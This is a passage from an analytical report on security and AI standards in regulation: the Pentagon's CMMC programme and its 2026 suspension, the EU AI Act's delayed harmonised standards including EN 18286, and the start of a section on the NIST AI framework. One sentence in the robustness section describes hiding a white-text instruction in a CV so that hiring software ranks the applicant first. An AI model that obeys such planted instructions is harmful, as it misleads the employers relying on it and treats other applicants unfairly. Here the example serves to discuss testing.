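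Most of the information at stake is unclassified. Agencies must still safeguard controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as engineering drawings for a vehicle part. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets out how organisations outside the government should protect it. Revision 2, published in 2020, contains 110 requirements. For instance, a company must ask certain users for proof of identity besides a password, log activity on its network, and promptly fix known software flaws.

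NIST cannot order private companies to follow the document. The Defense Department made it binding by contract, through clause 252.204-7012 of its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause also requires contractors to impose the same duty on subcontractors that handle the information.

For years, the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Each contractor wrote a security plan explaining how it met the requirements, and a plan of action for any it did not yet meet. Revision 2 sets no time limit for closing these gaps, as the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledges. A company could therefore leave the same gaps open for years.

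In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the requirements. From late 2020, contractors had to enter a compliance score in a government database. The score starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, so it can fall well below zero. Most contractors calculated their own scores, and by October 2024 the department's assessment centre had examined only 357 organisations.

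### Who checks whom

CMMC sorts contracts into three levels by the sensitivity of the information involved, and specifies who must assess the supplier at each. Only the highest level adds security requirements to those already in contracts.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, such as non-public details of an order | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
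| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The company itself or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from a companion document, SP 800-172 | The department's assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

A company that misses some level 2 requirements can pass conditionally if it scores at least 80 per cent and the rule allows the missing items to be fixed later. It then has 180 days to fix them and confirm the fixes in another assessment. This deadline removes the main weakness of the old plans of action, which could stay open indefinitely.

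The private assessors work for firms that the contractor chooses and pays. The Cyber AB, a non-profit body under contract to the department, accredits these firms. Each firm must pass a level 2 assessment by the government before it can assess others.

The word "maturity" in the programme's name is left over from the original 2020 version of CMMC. That version had five levels, and an organisation rose through them as its practices improved, as is normal in a maturity framework. In the current version, the required level depends on how sensitive a company's information is, so a company with excellent security but no sensitive information needs only level 1.

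### A reference that moved too fast, then not at all

Clause 7012 required compliance with whichever revision of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids. The reference was therefore dynamic, although each contract normally kept the revision it started with.

On 2 May 2024, the department issued a class deviation, an order that changes a clause across many contracts without a new rulemaking. It kept Revision 2 as the version contractors had to follow. NIST published Revision 3 twelve days later. Without the deviation, companies bidding from then on could have had to comply with Revision 3 immediately, while the department was building its assessment programme around Revision 2.

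Under Revision 3, a company would have about a third more to prove, even though the number of requirements fell from 110 to 97. An assessor checks each requirement against a list of assessment objectives, which are individual statements to confirm or reject, and the number of objectives rose from 320 to 422. NIST had combined some requirements, which reduced their number, while adding subjects such as supply chain risk. It also left blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how long an account may go unused before the company must disable it. The department did not publish its choices until April 2025.

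The department then made Revision 2 a static reference in part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule that establishes CMMC. In March 2026, almost two years after Revision 3 came out, GAO noted that the department had not adopted it. Officials at the bodies that accredit and train assessors told GAO they might need up to a year to update courses and examinations after any change. A certification programme is harder to move to a new edition than an ordinary rule because assessors as well as companies have to relearn the standard.

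The department could have avoided both problems by adopting each revision after a fixed delay unless it objected, as Congress arranged for the toy standard. Contractors would have had time to prepare, and officials would have needed a reason to keep the old text.

### Six years to start, eight months in force

The Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the department to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors by 1 February 2020, according to a proposed contracting rule (Department of Defense, 2024). An interim rule took effect in November 2020 and drew about 750 comments. Companies objected to the complexity and to the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, had many of these concerns.

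The department began an internal review in March 2021 and announced the simpler three-level version in November. It proposed a detailed rule more than two years later, in December 2023, and published the final version in October 2024. That rule created the programme, and a separate procurement rule put it into contracts on 10 November 2025.

The department planned to introduce the requirements over three years. Phase 1 mainly required self-assessment at levels 1 and 2. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required certification by a private assessment firm for many level 2 contracts. Government assessments at level 3 would have followed a year later.

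On 13 July 2026, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended phase 2. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, Duffey said the decision would stop certification from forcing companies out of the defence market. Davies had not yet told the Cyber AB about the suspension when she briefed reporters.

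### What the cost estimates count

The department estimated that its 2024 rule would cost about $4.0 billion a year, or $4.2 billion with a lower discount rate, according to GAO's short review, *Department of Defense* (2024). Official estimates for a single company ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. The department estimated that third-party certification would cost a small company about $105,000, including the annual affirmations between assessments.

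For the 15 and 110 requirements, these estimates cover only the cost of proving compliance, because existing clauses already required contractors to meet them. The additional level 3 requirements were new, so the department also counted the cost of implementing those. This is a normal way to estimate the effect of a rule, but the department had created CMMC because many contractors were not meeting the existing requirements. Those contractors would have to pay for the security as well as the assessment.

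According to DefenseScoop, officials cited a much higher figure in July 2026, based on Small Business Administration data. They said later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. If that figure includes the cost of the security measures, the suspension saves only part of it, because clause 7012 still requires those measures.

The Cyber AB (2026) had to meet the same 110 requirements and described its costs in response to the department's request for comments. It hired an outside company to run and secure its systems, bought an expensive government version of Microsoft's cloud service, and paid for a mock assessment before the real one. Its staff also spent a lot of time on documents. It argues that contractors' largest costs come from implementing and maintaining the requirements, and suggests tax credits, grants or a shared secure network for small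 firms. As the accreditation body, it has an interest in making certification look cheap compared with implementation. Still, cancelling the outside assessment would not solve the problem for a company that cannot afford the 110 requirements, because its existing contract already imposes them.

The government's labelling also adds to the expense. A 2010 executive order created the CUI system to replace more than 100 different markings across federal agencies. In 2026 contractors were still complaining that the Defense Department marked information inconsistently, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. If officials mark a harmless document as CUI, the supplier may have to protect every computer that handles it to the level 2 standard.

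### Whether there were enough assessors

Davies told reporters that only about 100 assessors were approved, too few for the more than 100,000 companies that needed outside assessments. She appears to have been counting assessment firms rather than people. The Cyber AB reported more than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors in August 2026, up from the 92 firms and 633 assessors GAO had counted the previous December.

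The 1,100 certified assessors were still far too few for 100,000 companies. A certificate lasts three years, so the companies would need about 33,000 assessments a year. The rule requires at least three certified assessors for each assessment, so 1,100 people could form about 370 teams. Each team would have to finish an assessment every four days, all year round. From early 2025 to August 2026, assessment firms certified about 2,000 companies in total.

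But the department planned to add the requirement to contracts gradually, so not all 100,000 companies needed certificates by November 2026. For medium and large companies, it had forecast 135 third-party assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when it says the original rollout would have finished. If the 100,000 figure is right, that would have required several times as many assessors as it had in August 2026.

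In March 2026, GAO warned that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage of private assessors. Officials replied that a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department agreed to address the problem, and suspended phase 2 four months later.

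The department had less drastic options. The Cyber AB proposes using two-person teams and replacing government investigations of assessors, which take several months, with commercial background checks. Each team would still have to assess a company about every six days to cover 100,000 companies. The department could also have begun with the contracts that posed the greatest risk and extended the requirement as the number of assessors grew. The 110 requirements had been in use for years, so the shortage of assessors was a reason to slow certification rather than to doubt the standard.

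### Does self-assessment work?

The Cyber AB calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" that the department has already tried. The body and the firms it accredits depend on certification for their business, so this opinion is unsurprising. But the inspector general's 2019 finding supports it, and the Cyber AB reports that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the mock and government assessments that followed. It explains that security staff are reluctant to report faults their managers may regard as poor performance.

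Surveys of contractors support the same conclusion. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar pattern in two surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security products or services to contractors and benefit if contractors feel unprepared, so the surveys are weaker evidence than the inspector general's report.

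Davies objected in September that a CMMC assessment shows a company's security at only one point in time, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also complained that the programme concentrates on data and does nothing to make a factory's production machinery resilient.

The Cyber AB partly agrees. It found that some of its own work served only to satisfy assessors, such as rewriting risk assessments to match the wording of the requirements. It also warns that a certified company must pay for another complete assessment whenever it makes a significant change to its network. That discourages the company from installing better security during the three years its certificate lasts, much as a static reference can hold back a whole industry. The Cyber AB proposes letting assessors examine only what has changed and reducing the burden on companies that monitor their systems continuously.

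These are good reasons to change how assessors work, but poor reasons to prefer self-assessment, which at level 2 also happens only every three years and relies on people with more to lose from finding a fault. The main arguments for the suspension are cost and the shortage of assessors.

### The reform task force

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. A request for comments about "reducing compliance burden" drew more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, by the 14 August deadline. Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop. People who answer such a request are not a representative sample, but their complaints show where the programme was causing trouble.

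In July, officials had not ruled out cancelling CMMC. The task force's report was due in mid-September. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. On 2 November, phase 2 was still suspended and self-assessment still required, according to Agency, a company that publishes compliance advice for contractors.

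Permanent changes would probably require another rulemaking, because the assessment system is part of a published regulation. About three years of rulemaking had already delayed the assessment firms' work, and the Cyber AB fears that they could not survive another long wait. It also wants existing certificates to keep their value. Davies told companies that had prepared early that their money was not wasted, since it had improved their security. That is true of the money spent on security measures, but less so of the fee for a certificate that most contracts no longer require. If early compliance brings no advantage, suppliers have good reason to wait the next time the department announces a deadline.

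### What contractors still owe

The suspension left most of the legal duties in place. The Department of War states that contractors must still protect information under clause 7012, assess themselves at level 1 or 2 where a contract calls for it, and affirm their compliance every year. It will also conduct selected government assessments against Revision 2. In the interim, it is using a list of ten basic standards called "Brilliant at the Basics" as a practical benchmark, according to *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) by the law firm McGuireWoods. A contractor that follows the list but ignores the rest of the 110 requirements would still breach its contract.

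Much of the remaining deterrent comes from the triple damages available under the False Claims Act. *CMMC Updates*, from the North Carolina business support centre NCMBC, points out that a signed affirmation in the government's database is a representation to the government. With fewer outside assessments, the government relies more on the accuracy of those affirmations.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was minus 142. The company did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The settlement came before CMMC entered contracts, so the liability does not depend on the programme continuing.

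The settlement gives other contractors a strong reason not to lie, but this kind of enforcement works slowly. The false score stayed in the database for almost two and a half years, and a whistleblower brought the lawsuit. The Act covers deliberate falsehoods and reckless disregard for the truth, but not a small manufacturer's honest misunderstanding of a requirement, which an attacker can exploit just as easily. An outside assessor might find such a mistake before any information is stolen.

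### An order to extend the model to AI

Congress wants to use the same structure for artificial intelligence. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must address threats such as tampering with training data and theft of the models, extend existing cybersecurity frameworks such as CMMC, and apply to contractors through the procurement rules. A progress report to Congress was due by 16 June 2026.

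The department suspended phase 2 less than a month after that date. The suspension does not cancel the order, since only Congress can repeal the statute. But after July, the department was still enforcing only the existing sets of 15 and 110 CMMC requirements, none of which are specific to AI. The 110 requirements already cover part of the problem, because a company that controls access to its network also makes its models harder to steal. However, an assessor cannot use them to tell whether someone has tampered with the training data. The department would need new requirements for that and people qualified to check them, and it has not yet found enough assessors for the existing ones.

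## European harmonised standards and the AI Act

The European Union passed the AI Act before anyone had written the standards meant to show companies how to comply. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the law. The Pentagon had a different problem, because its security standard was finished but it had too few people to check compliance with it.

The most demanding rules in the AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. These rules fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

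### The European method since 1985

European legislators once tried to write the technical details of products into law, which often took years of negotiation between governments. In 1985 they switched to the New Approach. Since then, many product laws have stated only "essential requirements", such as the rule that a toy must not poison a child, and left the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the method in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

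The Commission first requests a standard from one or more of three private bodies: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. At CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies appoint experts to a committee, which writes a draft. After a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, the national bodies vote on the text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

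Each citation is a static reference, so a revised edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites it too.

The Commission has less influence over harmonised standards than American nuclear regulators have over the boiler code, which they help to write. Its officials attend the European committees as observers without votes. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. But it can refuse to cite a standard. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

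### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

A company that does not follow a harmonised standard must design and pay for its own tests, and hope that the authorities in 27 countries find them convincing. Following the standard avoids this uncertainty, so most companies readily do so, and the standard ends up governing the market much as a regulation would.

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the crushed stone under its floors contained a mineral that swells. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private body. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of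 EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of acceptable quality under the contract. Following a standard therefore helps a company against a regulator, but the company may still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it. Public.Resource.Org, the American group that ASTM had sued for posting standards online, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law and free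 access to the law. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, but the Commission now accepts that it must disclose, on request, harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

*James Elliott* also made the Commission more careful, because the court stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies. The Commission wrote new guidance for officials on checking standards and began publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. These checks reduce the risk of a bad standard becoming law, but they take time.

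### Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act

Article 40 applies the 1985 method to artificial intelligence. A high-risk system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. These requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15, deal with risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

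The requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers that break them face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller companies the maximum is the lower of the two. Providers therefore have good reason to want guidance on what "appropriate" means.

Standards can also determine who checks a system. Most providers of high-risk systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment assess their own. A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. Similarly, product law lets manufacturers of some products containing AI skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards,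 but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. If those standards do not yet exist, or a company chooses not to use them, it may have to pay for an outside assessment.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the terms of the request or give too little protection to fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has cited no suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes them slightly harder to ignore than a harmonised standard. Once the Commission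 cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent the two bodies its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act was still a draft, so the committee had to write details for requirements that could change.

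The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the request. The first was in April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August.

The August deadline was never realistic. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The committee works by consensus, and its drafts must then go through a public enquiry and a vote, so these problems could hardly have been settled in six months.

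JTC 21 also could not just adopt an existing standard. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The Commission examined it for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk were fundamentally different from the Act's. International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. A recruitment company could see a wrongly rejected applicant as a small risk to its business, but under the Act the harm to the applicant would still count.

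In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. If a draft received a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage, they could publish it without the usual second vote. This saved months but removed a chance to catch mistakes, including any that the drafting committee introduced while responding to public comments.

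### How the missing standards postponed the law

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by other safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to apply.

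Its preamble gives the delayed standards as one reason. Others are the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The original date might have slipped even if the standards had been ready on time, but the legislators concluded that starting without standards and authorities would raise the cost of compliance too much.

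On paper, the lateness of the harmonised standards was an odd reason to postpone the law, because the standards are voluntary and Article 40 only offers a convenient way to meet requirements that a provider can meet by other means. The legislators' decision shows how little they trusted companies to comply without the standards. It also allowed the standards bodies' lateness to delay the law, which no vote in JTC 21 was supposed to be able to do. Some of the companies that the Act will regulate have experts on the committee and gain from delay, and nothing in the process penalises a committee for finishing late. This does not prove that anyone slowed the work deliberately, and the difficulty of the subject is enough to explain the delay.

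The postponement may last longer than 16 months for some systems. Article 111 of the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before that date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years. AI products tend to change quickly, so many will lose the exemption sooner, but the rule gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

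Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the member states chose the fixed dates instead. A flexible start would have matched the law more closely to the state of the standards, but companies could not have planned for it, and enforcement would have depended even more on how fast JTC 21 worked. With fixed dates, legislators are again relying on the standards being ready in time. Under the preamble, the Commission is to ensure that support is in place "in due time", but the preamble does not specify what happens if it is not.

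### EN 18286, the first standard to take effect

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. The citation came almost 41 months after the first request, but only three months after adoption. Most of the delay therefore came from writing the standard, whereas with the boiler code the long wait comes after ASME has finished an edition.

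CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", a strong claim for a document that sets out how organisations in any sector should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. The standard's main purpose is to help providers comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires written policies and procedures for thirteen matters, including design, testing, data management, record-keeping, reporting serious incidents, and assigning responsibilities to managers.

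A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will need a quality management system from 2 December 2027, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive fields. It can follow EN 18286 and write down, for example, who must approve a new version of the ranking model, which tests the model must pass first, and how customers can report a fault. If an inspector doubts that the quality management system satisfies Article 17, the company can point to the standard, and the inspector has to show what is wrong. A company that designed its own system without the standard would have to show that it complies.

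The company will still have to show that the software itself meets Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 may require a procedure for testing accuracy, but it does not establish that a particular ranking model is accurate enough, that its training data represents the people who apply, or that a recruiter can tell when to overrule it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard also covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but following company-wide procedures on these subjects does not prove that one product meets the specific requirements. Until the Commission cites standards for those requirements, the company must produce its own evidence. After its internal assessment, it signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act and takes responsibility for it.

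EN 18286 is a management-based standard, like the offshore industry's RP 75, and inspectors will find it just as hard to check anything beyond the paperwork. It makes sense that JTC 21 finished it first, because a committee can describe an orderly way to develop software without agreeing on how to measure whether the software is fair or robust.

The legal basis for applying the presumption to Article 17 is less clear than the announcements suggest. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15) and for certain duties of companies that make general-purpose models, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In the preamble to its revised request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Yet it tested ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible source of a presumption for Article 17, and the 2026 regulation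 refers to a presumption for both sections in its instructions on future standards. Authorities will therefore probably accept EN 18286 as enough for Article 17, but complete certainty would require a clearer Article 40 or a court ruling.

Small companies may not need the whole standard. The AI Act originally let only microenterprises set up a simplified quality management system. The 2026 regulation extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises, which account for most companies in the EU.

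EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity with a duty that does not apply until December 2027. Until then, they can try out the standard and report problems, and JTC 21 could revise it before anyone risks a fine. This would be the first real test of the standard, since AI companies could have had little experience with it when the Commission cited it. Oil companies, by contrast, had long used RP 75 before it became compulsory.

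### The standards still in draft

The other standards were still in development when the European Parliament's researchers updated their briefing on 21 October 2026. The most important ones for engineers deal with the system itself rather than the company. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, which helps investigators reconstruct an error. The online shop iTeh sells a Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has the same date (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026). Other drafts cover risk management, bias, data set quality, and accuracy and robustness.

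If the Commission again takes three months to cite a standard, CEN and CENELEC must adopt the remaining standards by the start of September 2027 for the citations to appear before the high-risk rules begin. Meeting that deadline would leave providers only days to apply the newly cited standards. To give providers a year, CEN and CENELEC would have had to finish by the end of summer 2026.

The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and another product law together, such as one on medical devices, without testing and documenting the same thing twice. But these standards are to build on the AI standards that the Commission has cited, and so far it has cited only one.

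The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Can anyone test accuracy and robustness?

Critics worry that AI standards will be too vague to test. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, shows the difficulty most clearly. Two inspectors who pressure-test the same steel tank will get the same result, but engineers testing software that ranks job applicants must first decide what a correct ranking is. If they use past recruiters' choices, a program that repeats the recruiters' mistakes will score well. If they use employees' later performance, they will have no data on the applicants the company rejected.

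Robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, is also hard to test. A tester can misspell words in a CV, change its layout, or hide an instruction in white text that tells the software to rank the applicant first. A system that withstands these three changes may fail on a fourth that nobody tried. Engineers understand steel well enough to predict how a tank that passes the pressure test will behave in use, but they have no comparable theory for most AI systems.

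A committee can write a standard that suits every kind of system by telling each provider to choose suitable measures, set its own thresholds and document the reasons. But two providers could then follow the standard and accept very different error rates, and an authority would be checking their explanations more than the accuracy of their systems.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is meant to prevent this. It covers whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether the tests are reproducible and can show objectively that a product meets the law. When the Commission applied the checklist to the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail, so the worry about vagueness is plausible. How far JTC 21 has solved the problem can only be judged from the final texts.

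Some vagueness is defensible because the Act covers systems as different as examination software and lift parts, and no single error rate could suit them all. In a young field, it is sensible for a general standard to specify how to measure and report accuracy, and for later standards to set the required levels for particular sectors. Article 15 already requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, so buyers will have something to compare. The danger is that a provider will gain a presumption of conformity from the general standard long before anyone has set the required levels.

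### Value choices in technical language

Even a precise standard may settle questions that engineers have no special authority to answer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the employer's required qualifications. A program that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women. A program that selects 40 of each must reject at least ten qualified men and accept at least ten unqualified women. Which result people consider fair depends on whether they think fairness means equal accuracy or equal chances, and on whether they trust the employer's idea of a qualification. A committee that writes a test for bias has to choose one measure of fairness or leave the choice to the provider.

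The Act itself creates many choices of this kind. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but does not specify to whom. Makers of pressure vessels also have to decide how much risk to accept, but people largely agree on the need to prevent explosions and agree much less about discrimination or surveillance.

In its checklist, the Commission tells standards bodies not to interpret legal requirements, but it also demands tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to do both. If the law requires a risk to be "acceptable", a committee can hardly write an objective test for it without deciding what the word means.

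Officially, public institutions make the final decision on harmonised standards. The Commission will compare each standard with the Act before citing it, and the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Under Article 41, weak protection of fundamental rights is grounds for replacing a standard with common specifications. These powers work best against obvious defects. An official reviewing hundreds of technical clauses could easily miss a political choice written as a formula, especially if the committee's deliberations are secret.

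### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, which draws on interviews with more than ten people involved in the work. The group accuses Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and other large companies of promoting weak standards, and says independent experts were outnumbered and underfunded. It had asked the European Commission how a process with no public minutes or list of participants could be accountable. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of the standards bodies.

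Outsiders can do little to check whether large companies dominate the committee. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the organisations involved in the work. Their code of conduct also restricts what experts may reveal about who said what and whom the speakers work for. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

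To defend the balance of JTC 21, the Commission cites a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is some evidence, but the Commission admits it has no official statistics. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a company that pays several people to attend every meeting can have more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

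Other interests also have some influence on the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on the quality management standard, EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to that standard from the start, and the European Trade Union Confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives these three organisations and an environmental group a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in all fields, including AI.

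Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the EU to apply the rules for its own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest, to the standards committees. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems and have much of the necessary knowledge. That is a good argument against banning their experts, but it does not justify withholding the names of their employers from the public.

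The group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued that the 2024 judgment on access to standards covers only standards that the Commission has cited. In its view, drafts and the minutes of the meetings behind them are not part of EU law, because a draft has no legal effect, and publishing them would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho was not satisfied, and pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

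The Commission's commercial argument is stronger for drafts than for the other documents. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and free drafts might reduce those sales, but disclosing which companies' experts helped write EN 18286 would not. The public enquiry lets outsiders comment, but only after the committee has made most of its choices.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to do more to ensure that the standards bodies work openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to act, and the Commission says that private bodies decide their own internal rules. But the Commission has some leverage because it sets the terms of its requests to those bodies. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved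 small companies and civil society.

The EU may soon replace the 2012 law that governs European standardisation in general. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation. Legislators could use the new regulation to require public minutes and participant lists, but they would have to act quickly to affect the AI standards now in draft.

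### If the standards fail again

Common specifications would address several of these criticisms. The Commission would write them, representatives of the member states would vote on them, and anyone could read them free of charge. The Commission could also use them for the most political questions, such as how to measure bias, and leave subjects like logging to the standards bodies.

In February 2026, however, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and, if necessary, fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its caution is understandable, because officials would face the same difficulty as JTC 21 in measuring accuracy and robustness, with fewer engineers to help them. Companies might also stop contributing to standards that the Commission seemed ready to replace.

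If the EU waits for the finished standards before starting on an alternative, it will have little time to write one. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it gives no presumption of conformity, and a provider that needs harmonised standards or common specifications to avoid an outside assessment cannot use guidance instead. If important standards are still missing in the second half of 2027, the EU will have to choose between enforcing broad requirements without them and postponing the law a second time.

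## The NIST AI risk framework in Colorado and Texas law

The European Union passed its AI law before the accompanying standards were ready, whereas Colorado and Texas used an existing document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado made the framework part of a legal duty in 2024 but replaced the law before the duty applied. Texas gave the framework a small role in a defence that few companies are likely to need.

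### What the framework asks for

In a 2020 statute, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives the release date as 26 January 2023 and calls the process "consensus-driven". But NIST wrote the text itself, so the framework is a government document rather than a consensus standard. NIST intends it for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector.

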